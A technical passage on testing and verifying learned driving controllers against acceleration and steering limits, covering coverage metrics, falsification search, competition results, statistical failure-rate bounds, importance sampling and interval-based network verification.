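Replaying recorded drives gives realistic traffic, but other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the learned controller brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it. Recordings also contain few rare events.

Random sampling is easy and counts every run equally, which helps with later statistics, but it too tends to miss rare conditions. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that the ten built-in maps of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts, so random routes seldom reach one. The tester can fix this by choosing the road type first and then sampling everything else.

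A full grid covers every combination of a few values per parameter. Ten parameters with ten values each need 10^10 runs, which take about 116 days at 1,000 runs a second. An eleventh parameter raises this to more than three years. Even a grid this large can miss faults that fall between its values. For example, ten evenly spaced speeds from 5 to 30 m/s include 24.4 and 27.2 m/s but nothing between them, so the grid misses a fault that occurs only from 25 to 27 m/s. With 10,000 runs, a grid over ten parameters can include fewer than three values of each, while random sampling tests 10,000 different speeds.

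Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each parameter occur at least once with every value of each other parameter. Two parameters with ten values each have 100 combinations, so at least 100 runs are necessary. A simple construction uses 121 runs, one for each pair of integers i and j from 0 to 10. In run (i, j), parameter c, with c from 0 to 9, takes the value (i·c + j) mod 11. Because 11 is prime, each pair of values occurs exactly once for any two parameters. The parameters only have values 0 to 9, so any of these can replace the value 10 wherever it occurs.

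These 121 runs find any violation that depends on one or two parameters, provided that the chosen values include ones that trigger it. They can miss a violation that needs a particular combination of speed, curvature and start offset, because these three parameters have 1,000 combinations and 121 runs can cover at most 121 of them.

### What coverage scores leave out

Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have reached. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) explains that simpler counts can't replace it, because kilometres driven and scenarios simulated have no upper limit, and the number of failures found means little when the total is unknown.

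To measure parameter coverage, the tester divides each parameter's range into bins and counts the bins that at least one run used. With ten parameters of ten bins each, ten runs can fill every bin while trying only ten of the 10^10 combinations. *WM-Cov* (2026) therefore combines this count with the share of pairs covered, on the grounds that driving failures often come from interactions between context and behaviour.

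Coverage of scenario categories counts the types of situation, such as a cut-in or a sharp bend, that occur in at least one run. Even full coverage leaves most of the variation within each type untested, along with any type missing from the list. The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that even a search that found every critical case within the chosen parameter ranges could miss critical cases of the same type outside those ranges.

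Coverage of the operational design domain counts the parts of the declared domain that the runs have entered. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) warns that a test can enter a part of the domain without exposing a fault there. For example, one run on a wet bend with a start offset of 0.1 m covers the "wet bend" part of the domain, but the controller may still steer too abruptly from an offset of 0.9 m. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

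State coverage divides the car's possible offsets, headings, speeds and wheel angles into cells and counts those the car entered. This is useful for learned controllers because it shows where the closed loop went as well as where it started. But a run visits only a few of the states in a cell, and controllers with memory can respond differently to the same state. Li and colleagues note that coverage methods assume an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if started from any state along the way, but that many autopilots would not.

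Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, tested whether covering more situations reveals more faults. They put seven faults into the software of a simple simulated car, such as halving the range at which it detected road markings. They divided the possible situations into 216 cells and compared random tests with a generator that ran a random map only if the map filled a new cell. With equal computing time, the coverage-guided tests filled about 80 per cent of the cells and the random tests 36 per cent, yet the two methods revealed the faults about equally well. The experiment favoured random testing, since the faults were among the easiest to trigger and the cells depended on just three distances.

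Neuron coverage looks inside the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Its argument was that a handful of inputs could execute all of a network's code while activating fewer than 34 per cent of its neurons. Later work has mostly failed to link such scores to faults:

- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined several measures. One of them, which scores how unusual the activations are compared with those from training data, correlated positively with faults in only 3 of 30 configurations.
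- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. One coverage measure had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of images altered to fool the network, so sets with more of these images tended to score *lower*.
- The replication study *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found test generation guided by coverage less effective than methods that follow the network's gradients. However, retraining with the gradient methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided tests had found, so the two kinds of test are not interchangeable.

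Some of these scores don't behave like coverage, which should never fall when tests are added. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined a leading measure based on the variance of neuron outputs. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

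Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and a small steering network might differ. A more basic problem is that neuron coverage scores each input separately, while the steering rate depends on two successive commands. A test set could therefore activate every neuron without containing an abrupt change of steering.

### Falsification as minimisation

Falsification is an automated search for a run that breaks a requirement. It treats the margin as a function of the scenario parameters and looks for its minimum:

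1. Choose the parameters and their permitted ranges.
2. Simulate a run and compute its margin.
3. Use the margins found so far to choose the next parameter values.
4. Repeat until a margin is negative or the budget runs out.
5. Repeat any violating run from its saved inputs and check it with a separate program.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 during its first 20 seconds. Seven control points describe the throttle and three describe the brake, spread over 50 seconds, so the search has ten parameters. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a margin of +0.42. Full throttle at all seven points gives a margin of −0.21, which is a counterexample.

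Most falsification tools treat the simulator as a black box and use an optimiser that needs no derivatives. A common choice is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws a group of parameter settings from a normal distribution, simulates them, and moves the distribution's centre towards the settings with the smallest margins. It also adapts the distribution's shape so that later draws spread further in directions that have led to smaller margins.

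A toy version of the running example shows one round. Suppose a controller steers by 0.005 rad for every metre of offset from the lane centre, the wheels start straight, and only the first command counts. With an offset of e metres, the steering rate in the first control period is 0.05e rad/s. Above about 6 m/s the limit is 13.5/v² rad/s, so the margin, as a share of the limit, is 1 − e·v²/270. The search starts around 12 m/s and 0.40 m, where the margin is 0.79, and draws six settings:

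| Speed (m/s) | Offset (m) | Margin | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.64 | yes |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.72 | yes |
| 11 | 0.60 | 0.73 | yes |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.87 | no |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.89 | no |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.90 | no |

The average of the best three settings is 13.7 m/s and 0.47 m, where the margin is 0.68. (CMA-ES gives better settings more weight, but this example uses a plain average for simplicity.) Further rounds increase the speed and offset until a run breaks the limit, such as the run at 20 m/s and 0.70 m, where the margin is −0.04.

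The toy problem is easy because the margin falls steadily towards the violation. A real margin is the minimum over several signals and thousands of moments, so it has kinks and local minima, and improving anything except the worst moment leaves it unchanged. If a violation is confined to a small region and the margins around it look normal, the optimiser finds it only by luck.

### Adaptive stress testing

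Adaptive stress testing chooses disturbances during a run, whereas falsification as described so far fixes all parameters before the run starts. At each step, a second program, the adversary, selects a disturbance such as an error in the measured lane position or a change in another car's speed. The adversary learns which disturbances to select by reinforcement learning or tree search. It receives a reward for causing a violation and a penalty if the run ends without one, and the penalty is smaller the closer the run came to a violation. At every step, it also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which favors likelier disturbances.

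The last term directs the search towards *likely* violations. Suppose the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, and two sequences of five both make the car exceed its steering rate limit. One contains a single error of five standard deviations and four errors of zero, and the other contains five errors of one standard deviation. Apart from a shared constant, their log-probabilities are −12.5 and −2.5, so the second sequence is about 22,000 times as likely, and the term favours it. This ranking depends on the assumed probabilities. If real lane-position errors persist from one step to the next, a model with independent errors will rank the failures wrongly.

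### Success rates in ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that test and verify control systems. In its falsification category, each tool gets ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulated runs per trial. None of the benchmarks has a steering limit. The closest requirements are for the car with throttle and brake. One is the speed limit of 120 described above. Another says that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must not reach a speed of 35 within 4 seconds, which in effect limits average acceleration.

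These results are for throttle and brake signals that change in steps, and come from *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). The run counts are averages over successful trials.

| Tool | Search method | Speed limit | Acceleration requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | none | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 157 runs |
| ARIsTEO | fast approximate model of the system | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 270 runs |
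| ATheNA | simulated annealing with hand-written guidance | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 131 runs |
| ForeSee | tree search with CMA-ES | 8 of 10, 473 runs | 10 of 10, 108 runs |
| CRLFal | reinforcement learning | 10 of 10, 31 runs | 10 of 10, 34 runs |
| GLLMPro | large language model | 10 of 10, 1 run | 10 of 10, 31 runs |

Random sampling needed fewer runs than ARIsTEO to find violations of the acceleration requirement, because they are common enough that a more sophisticated search helps little. But 15,000 random runs never broke the speed limit, because breaking it takes nearly full throttle for 20 seconds. CRLFal was limited to 100 runs per trial. Like adaptive stress testing, it chooses inputs during the run, but its reward depends on how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation rather than on how probable the inputs are.

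The language model probably succeeded on the first run because GLLMPro gives it the requirement and the names of the signals, and anyone who reads "throttle" and "speed" will try full throttle. The benchmark has also been public for years, so the model may have seen it in training. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared their own tool, which also uses a language model, with the 2025 competitors. It ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements but found nothing within 100 runs on four others. Common sense about cars does not help much when the fault lies in a network's learned behaviour. On a neural network that controls a levitating magnet, the tool succeeded in 1 of 10 trials, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 39 runs on average.

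The competition also re-simulates the reported counterexamples, which revealed a rounding problem. Some valid throttle inputs were just below 61.2 degrees, which was not allowed, and the exported files rounded them up to that value, so counterexamples should be saved at full precision.

### Failed searches and failure rates

A search that finds no violation may have stopped too early or used the wrong method. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a neural network controls a steam condenser and must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. According to *ARCH-COMP 2025*, a tool called FReaK found a violation in all ten trials, after 45 runs on average, while every other tool that tried failed. FReaK fits a simpler model to the simulated runs, computes that model's worst trajectory, tries it on the real simulator and refits the model. It did not enter in 2026, and no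 other tool found a violation that year, so someone who saw only the 2026 results could easily have thought the condenser was safe.

Statistical estimates from a search need the same caution. Part-X, another method in the competition, estimates how much of the input space violates a requirement. For the condenser in 2025, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on this estimate was zero. The tools could use different descriptions of the input signal, so Part-X and FReaK may have searched somewhat different spaces. But Part-X also gave an upper bound of zero for a benchmark with five cars in a row, even though its own search had found violations in nine of ten trials.

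A successful search does not give a failure rate either. If CMA-ES uses 300 runs and 120 of them break a limit, the 40 per cent depends on how the optimiser chose its runs, because it concentrates them where it has already found violations. Estimating the rate for real driving requires importance sampling, which weights each run by the probability of its conditions on the road divided by the probability that the search samples them, so both probabilities must be known.

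Some violations are not the controller's fault. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis that attributed 151 of 192 accidents found by the search tool AV-Fuzzer to other vehicles. Other vehicles can also force a controller to break an acceleration limit. If a car cuts in close enough, the controller must either brake harder than the limit allows or crash. To check whether a violation was avoidable, testers can run the same scenario with a reference controller, such as an MPC with the limits as hard constraints. If the MPC completes the run safely, the learned controller could have done so too. If the MPC fails, the scenario may be impossible, or the MPC may not be good enough.

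### Inside and outside the training conditions

Testers often generate test runs with the same program that produced the training data, changing only the random seed. This is a sensible first test, and a violation there is serious because it occurs in the kind of conditions the controller was trained on. But runs without violations are only weak evidence that the controller will stay within its limits in other conditions. *In the Driver's Seat* reports practitioners' concern that learned systems may behave differently in conditions missing from development.

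When many parameters vary, test runs usually have at least one parameter outside its training range. Suppose training covered the middle 90 per cent of each of ten parameter ranges. If test runs sample the full ranges uniformly and independently, about 65 per cent of them will have at least one parameter outside its training range. The report should give separate results for these runs and for those with every parameter inside its training range, because a single pass rate hides the difference.

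Errors compound during a run, so the car can reach states far from the training data even when the scenario parameters match. It therefore also helps to compute, for every step of every run, the distance from the car's state to the nearest state in the training data, with each quantity scaled to its usual range. The steps with the largest distances are good starting points for further runs.

### Manoeuvres that strain each limit

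For the acceleration limit, the hardest ordinary event is a slower car cutting in. Matching its speed requires a deceleration of at least Δv²/(2d), where Δv is the speed difference and d is the gap. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, a gap of 10 m requires 5 m/s², so any controller that stays within 3 m/s² will either hit the car or have to steer around it. A gap of 20 m is hard but possible, requiring 2.9 m/s² if the brakes take 0.3 s to respond. Queues just beyond a bend also test braking. Short slip roads test forward acceleration, since going from 15 to 25 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 67 m.

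Above about 4 m/s, the steering angle limit is effectively a limit on lateral acceleration, so the controller gets closest to it in bends. At 25 m/s, a bend with a radius of 208 m requires the full 3 m/s² allowed. A radius of 250 m requires 2.5 m/s² and leaves only 0.002 rad of steering for corrections. Starting the car towards the outside of such a bend, or making the bend tighten halfway, forces the controller to correct when it has the least room. Below 4 m/s, the tests should include turns near the car's minimum radius of about 4.9 m.

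A controller is most likely to break the steering rate limit when the target path changes suddenly. Typical cases are an evasive lane change, a lane marking that disappears and reappears elsewhere, and a start state whose wheel angle does not match the first command. For a 3.5 m lane change in which the lateral acceleration follows one full sine wave over T seconds, the peak jerk is 4π²·3.5/T³. The lane change must last at least 3.0 s to keep the jerk within 5 m/s³, whereas the lateral acceleration limit alone would allow 2.7 s. A 2.8 s lane change therefore breaks the rate limit derived from jerk while the steering angle stays within its own limit.

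A learned controller can pass the hardest feasible version of a manoeuvre and still fail an easier one. Li and colleagues tested eight autopilots in merges, lane changes and intersections. All four that used a single learned system from sensors to driving sometimes failed a test after passing a harder one, in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of cases in the affected scenario types. Only one of the four built from separate modules did this. For a learned controller, a cut-in test should therefore cover gaps of 30, 40 and 60 m as well as 20 m, and the bend and lane change tests need similar series of easier cases.

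## What can be claimed when no run breaks a limit

Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 randomly drawn runs and finds no violation. Other runs may still break a limit, but if the draws were independent and the controller did not change during testing, this result puts an upper bound on how common such runs can be.

### The bound for zero violations

Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn run breaks a limit. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^N. If p were 1 per cent, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be about 1 in 23,000, so the tester can rule that value out. If p were 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 37 per cent, so that value remains plausible. The usual convention rules out every p that would give a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest remaining value solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives

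p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/N.

| Clean runs | Bound on p at 95% confidence | With one-minute runs, does not exclude one violation every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5.6 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 56 hours |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1.9 years |

After 1,000 clean runs, someone who drives an hour a day could still meet a violation every week. Excluding a rate of one violation per million runs takes about three million clean runs, or 5.7 years of simulated driving. The last column also assumes that a long drive behaves like many short ones, but one-minute runs can't reveal a fault that takes ten minutes to develop.

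The 95 per cent means that a tester who always uses this method will state too low a bound in at most 5 per cent of tests. It is not the probability that p is below 0.3 per cent, which would depend on how plausible each value of p was before the test. The number of runs needed grows slowly as the confidence rises. At 99 per cent the bound is 4.6/N, and for the same bound, a one-in-a-billion chance of error takes only about seven times as many runs as a 5 per cent chance.

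The same arithmetic applies to road tests. If a car fails at a constant rate per mile, ten miles without a failure rule out only rates above one failure every 3.3 miles. A car that fails once in a thousand miles completes ten miles without a failure 99 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in a million miles does so 99.999 per cent of the time, so a ten-mile test can barely distinguish them.

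### When some runs break a limit

If k of the N runs break a limit, the upper bound is the p at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of 5 per cent:

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N−j) = 0.05

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which the Python library SciPy computes with `beta.ppf(0.95, k+1, N-k)`. A two-sided interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, so its lower end is `beta.ppf(0.025, k, N-k+1)`, or zero if k is zero.

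| Violations in 1,000 runs | Upper bound, 95% | Two-sided interval, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0 to 0.37% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.003 to 0.56% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 0.06 to 0.87% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.48 to 1.8% |

The usual interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work here because with no violations the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value zero. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing controllers whose internals the tester cannot see, uses the exact bound for this reason. It also counts a run as a failure if the controller doesn't complete its task. Otherwise a controller could pass by ending every run early, and in the running example a car that never moved off would have no violations.

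A small number of trials leaves a wide confidence interval around the failure rate. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) simulated a car overtaking on a two-way road, with learned backup controllers that take over when they predict a collision or a departure from the road. In 50 trials each, the original controller failed in 46 per cent, a combination of five backups in 4 per cent, and the best single backup in 2 per cent. The exact 95 per cent intervals are 32 to 61 per cent for the original controller and 0.5 to 14 per cent for the combination, so the backups clearly help. But the combination failed in only one more trial than the best single backup, which is no basis for preferring the single backup.

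### The smallest margin carries the same guarantee

The checker also reports a margin for each run. Suppose the smallest margin in 1,000 clean runs was 0.12, meaning that a signal reached 88 per cent of its limit. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.3 per cent of runs have a margin below 0.12. This is a stronger claim than the one about violations, and it uses the same runs.

The statement is false only if none of the 1,000 draws came from the worst 0.3 per cent of all possible runs, ranked by margin. The probability of that is 0.997^1000, or about 5 per cent, however the margins are distributed. This calculation does not bound how bad the worst 0.3 per cent are, so some of those runs may far exceed a limit.

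Conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to bound future ones, gives a similar result. If the tester draws one more run, each of the 1,001 runs is equally likely to have the smallest margin, so the probability that the new run has it is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. This figure is an average over all the sets of 1,000 runs that the tester might have drawn. The 0.3 per cent figure is higher because it allows for an unusually lucky set.

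*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that both figures also follow from the scenario approach, a theory of optimisation in which random samples replace a constraint that should hold for nearly all cases. Here the problem is to find the largest number that no sampled margin falls below. It has one adjustable value, and its solution is the smallest sampled margin.

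The scenario approach can also cover a design tuned on the sampled runs, if the problem is convex (roughly, if it has no separate local optima). *From Global to Local* (2026) gives a simple sufficient rule, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), where N is the number of runs, ε the permitted violation rate, β the chance of error and d the number of adjustable values. With ε at 0.3 per cent and β at 5 per cent, three adjustable values need about 4,000 runs. A network with 10,000 weights would need about 6.7 million, and the rule would still not cover it because training a network is not a convex problem. For a learned controller, it is more practical to finish training first and then test on new runs.

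The worst run may be an outlier, so a tester may prefer to set aside the r worst runs and report the next-smallest margin. With r = 5 and 1,000 runs, the tester reports the sixth-smallest margin and can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a new run having a smaller one is at most 1.05 per cent. This bound holds only if the tester chooses r before seeing the margins. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, point out that *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) chose r from the observed violations. Their correction divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all the possible values of r, which raises the bound here to about 2 per cent.

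Counting violations of a limit fixed in advance needs no such correction, because the Clopper–Pearson bound already accounts for the count being random. Tabbara and colleagues also derive their guarantee from the observed number of failures, using a conformal argument. The upper bound from their formula happens to equal the Clopper–Pearson bound, so it is correct even though the conformal argument does not justify it.

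### What counts as one run

Successive steps in a run are not independent tests, because they share the same road, the same start and nearly the same state. With a control period of 0.1 s, 1,000 one-minute runs contain 600,000 steps, and treating these as independent would give an upper bound of 0.0005 per cent on the share of steps that break a limit. If a violating run stays over its limit from start to finish, the true bound is 0.3 per cent, 600 times as high.

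Cutting long drives into short pieces causes the same problem. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, avoid it by treating a whole driving session as one unit and scoring it by its worst moment. They used 150 recorded sessions to calibrate a lower bound on the distance between a planned path and other road users, and 150 others to test it. The bound was meant to hold in 90 per cent of sessions, and it held in 93.3 to 96.7 per cent of the test sessions, depending on how the planner predicted traffic. The 90 per cent conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 150 sessions, the failure rate could be as high as about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Chang and Ahmed tested planned paths against recorded traffic, and they claim no guarantee for the closed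 loop.

Runs can also depend on each other through shared settings. If 1,000 runs use only 100 road layouts, with ten starts on each, and the layout determines whether the controller fails, the tester effectively has 100 runs and an upper bound of 3 per cent on the failure rate. The tester should either draw a new layout for every run or count layouts instead of runs. The simulator must also be reset before each run so that no traffic or actuator states carry over.

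Repeating a scenario in a deterministic simulator adds no evidence, because the result does not change. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) notes that outcomes in CARLA vary even with a fixed traffic seed. One CARLA run that breaks no limit therefore does not show that the same scenario will break none next time. The bound still holds for CARLA if every run uses a newly drawn scenario, because the tester then samples the simulator's own variation along with the scenarios.

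### Only the sampled distribution

The bound applies to runs drawn the same way as the tested ones. Grids, pairwise sets and directed searches are not random draws from a distribution of drives, so they give no such bound when no run breaks a limit. A search that finds no violation may still be good evidence in other ways.

A random sample has a similar limitation if conditions on the road differ from those in the sample. Suppose 1 per cent of the sampled runs include a wet bend, and violations can happen only there. If the overall violation rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, up to 30 per cent of runs with a wet bend could break a limit. On a winter route where 20 per cent of drives include a wet bend, that would be up to 6 per cent of all drives. In general, if no condition is more than c times as frequent on the road as in the sample, the bound for the road is c times the bound for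 the sample. If a condition is missing from the sample, there is no bound. These bounds also assume that the simulator is accurate.

### One controller, chosen beforehand

Training usually produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of the network. Suppose 20 of them all violate a limit in 0.3 per cent of runs. Each then has a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a violation. If their results were independent, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one checkpoint did so, and a tester who reported only that checkpoint would be reporting a result that was due to chance.

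The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by the number of candidates. For 20 checkpoints that leaves 0.25 per cent each, and the bound becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/1000), or 0.6 per cent instead of 0.3. This holds even when all 20 checkpoints are tested on the same 1,000 runs. Picking the winner first and then testing it on 1,000 new runs brings the bound back to 0.3 per cent, and adds only 1,000 simulations to the 20,000 already used for the selection.

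Comparing candidates on the same runs is good practice. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), each pair of agents drove the same 1,000 scenarios, so neither got an easier set. Comparisons based on few runs are still unreliable. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot learning, cites a case with 20 trials per controller in which a gap of 18 percentage points still left a chance of more than one in ten that the worse controller was ahead.

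A retrained controller needs new runs because the earlier ones tested a different controller. If the developers trained it on the violations from the last test, passing that test again shows mainly that it learned those cases. Dropping a violating run because it looks unrealistic also undermines the bound, unless the rule for excluding runs was set before the test.

### A test of robot controllers

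In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) built such tests into training. They trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart and to fly a small four-rotor drone. The limits covered positions, speeds, angles and commands, including 10 N of force on the cart and 15 N of thrust per rotor.

Their program trains a network on a set of start states and disturbances, then tests it on newly drawn ones. If any runs break a limit or perform worse than required, the program adds them to the training set and resumes training. Once a test finds no failures, the program widens the range of start states and repeats the process. Each test is meant to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that at most 1 per cent of runs fail. This takes 459 runs without a failure, according to the formula for zero violations.

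The final networks broke no limits in testing. The range of start states tested was 6 times as large for the cart, and 224 times as large for the drone, as the range in which a conventional linear controller is provably safe under a simplified model. Over the same ranges, four controllers trained by standard reinforcement learning broke limits in 7 to 20 per cent of runs for the cart and 15 to 54 per cent for the drone. The comparison is not quite even, because only the new method could learn from the violations its tests found.

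Networks from the first stage of training had passed the same kind of test over a smaller range. But one of them failed to stabilise the cart, and neither of the two drone networks completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator. The guarantee from that test covered only the first simulator and the start states sampled in it.

Testing one network after another until one passes also raises the chance of a false pass, even when every test uses new runs. A network that fails slightly more than 1 per cent of the time has nearly a 1 per cent chance of passing. If developers test 50 such networks, the chance that at least one passes is almost 40 per cent. Developers who expect several attempts can keep the total chance of a false pass below 5 per cent, however many attempts they make, by allowing 2.5 per cent for the first test, 1.25 per cent for the second, and so on. To show a failure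 rate below 0.3 per cent, the first attempt then needs about 1,230 clean runs, and each later attempt needs 231 more than the one before.

### Importance sampling for rare violations

Importance sampling, the weighting that corrects the failure rate of a directed search, can also reduce the number of runs needed. The tester draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road, and weights each run by the probability of its conditions on the road divided by their probability in the test. The estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the runs that break a limit, divided by the total number of runs.

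Suppose 1 drive in 10,000 includes an icy bend, and the controller breaks a limit in 20 per cent of those drives and in no others. The true rate of drives that break a limit is then 0.002 per cent. Among 1,000 ordinary random runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that none includes an icy bend. If the tester instead puts an icy bend in half of the runs, about 100 of the 1,000 will break a limit. Each of those 100 runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 0.002 per cent, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than five million runs for the same precision.

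*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two such methods found failures of a commercial self-driving truck when another vehicle cut in, while ordinary random sampling found none.

But the estimate can be badly wrong even when its standard error is small. Suppose the controller also breaks the steering rate limit in 1 of every 5,000 drives without ice, when a lane marking disappears and reappears. The true rate is then 0.022 per cent. There is about a 90 per cent chance that this second fault will not occur in any of the 500 runs without ice. In that case the estimate will still be around 0.002 per cent, eleven times too low, and its standard error will be as small as before. If the fault does occur in one of those runs, that run's weight is about 2, ten thousand times that of an icy run, and the estimate rises to 0.2 per cent,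 nine times too high.

The method can fail in this way when the test distribution does not cover the target well (*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, 2025). At a minimum, every violating condition must have some chance of appearing in the test (*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, 2025). The example meets this requirement but still goes wrong because the chance is too small for 500 runs.

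A careful tester would therefore report the two parts separately. An estimated 0.002 per cent of all drives break a limit on an icy bend, while for drives without ice, 500 clean runs only show that at most 0.6 per cent break one. Importance sampling makes the claim about ice precise, but it doesn't help with faults that nobody thought to sample. The weights also depend on the assumed frequency of icy bends, so if these bends are ten times as common as assumed, violations on them are ten times as common as estimated.

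### What a report may say

After 1,000 clean runs, a careful report may write:

"Controller version 14, fixed before the test, broke no limit in 1,000 one-minute runs drawn independently from the distribution in Annex A. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.3 per cent of runs from that distribution would break a limit in this simulator."

It may not write:

- "The controller stays within its limits." Only a proof that covers every permitted state could support this.
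- "The controller stays within its limits 99.7 per cent of the time." The 0.3 per cent is an upper bound on the share of runs, not a measured share of driving time.
- "The controller is safe with 95 per cent probability." The confidence level belongs to the test method, and the limits do not cover collisions.
- "On the road, the controller will break a limit at most once every 5.6 hours." This would require real drives to match the sampled runs, and the real car to match the simulated one.

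## Proving the limits for every input and every trajectory

A proof can establish that no permitted state leads to a violation, which random runs cannot do. A verifier, the program that looks for such a proof, works with sets of inputs instead of single ones. For each set, it computes a range guaranteed to contain every command the network can give. If that range lies within the limit, so does every command. The proof can cover the network alone or, with much more difficulty, the closed loop of network and vehicle.

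### The rate limit compares two commands

A scaled tanh output keeps the steering angle within its limit for every input, but the steering rate still needs a proof. With a range of ±0.4 rad, the command can change by up to 0.8 rad in one 0.1 s control period, a rate of 8 rad/s, which is twenty times the limit in the running example.

One way to state the rate limit is to compare two outputs. For all inputs x and x′ that can occur one control period apart, the network π must satisfy

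|π(x′) − π(x)| ≤ 0.04 rad

The verifier receives two copies of the network with identical weights and a description of which inputs can occur one after the other. Without that description, the verifier would compare the outputs for a car at the left edge of the lane with those for a car at the right edge, and almost any useful controller would fail the check.

Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language for neural network verification queries, could not express properties that apply one network several times. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the limitations of version 1.0. Version 2.0 allows such properties, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) gives it a formal syntax and semantics, so two tools should no longer interpret the same query differently.

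The other way is to add the previous command to the state. The limit then becomes |π(x) − δprev| ≤ 0.04, which involves the network only once. A verifier can check this directly if the network receives δprev as an input. Otherwise, the verifier also needs information about which previous commands can occur with which states, which requires analyzing the closed loop.

A Lipschitz constant often gives a quicker answer. It is a number K such that changing an input by some amount never changes the output by more than K times that amount. When the inputs have different units, it is convenient to use one constant for each. Take a car on a straight road at 25 m/s, where the jerk limit allows the steering command to change by 0.0022 rad per control period. Suppose the command changes by at most 0.005 rad per metre of offset and 0.1 rad per radian of heading error. With heading errors up to 0.05 rad,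 the offset changes by at most 0.125 m in 0.1 s. While the lateral acceleration stays within 3 m/s², the heading changes by at most 0.012 rad. The command therefore changes by at most

0.005 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.0018 rad

which is within the limit. This assumes that the measured offset moves as smoothly as the car does. If a lane marking disappears and reappears half a metre away, the command may jump by 0.0025 rad, and the proof no longer applies.

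### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest way to bound a network's output is to push intervals through it, layer by layer. Here is a network small enough to do on paper:

δ = 0.2·ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.2·ReLU(x1 − x2)

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Both inputs lie in [−1, 1], so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie in [−2, 2]. After the ReLU, each lies in [0, 2], so δ lies between 0 and 0.2·2 + 0.2·2 = 0.8 rad.

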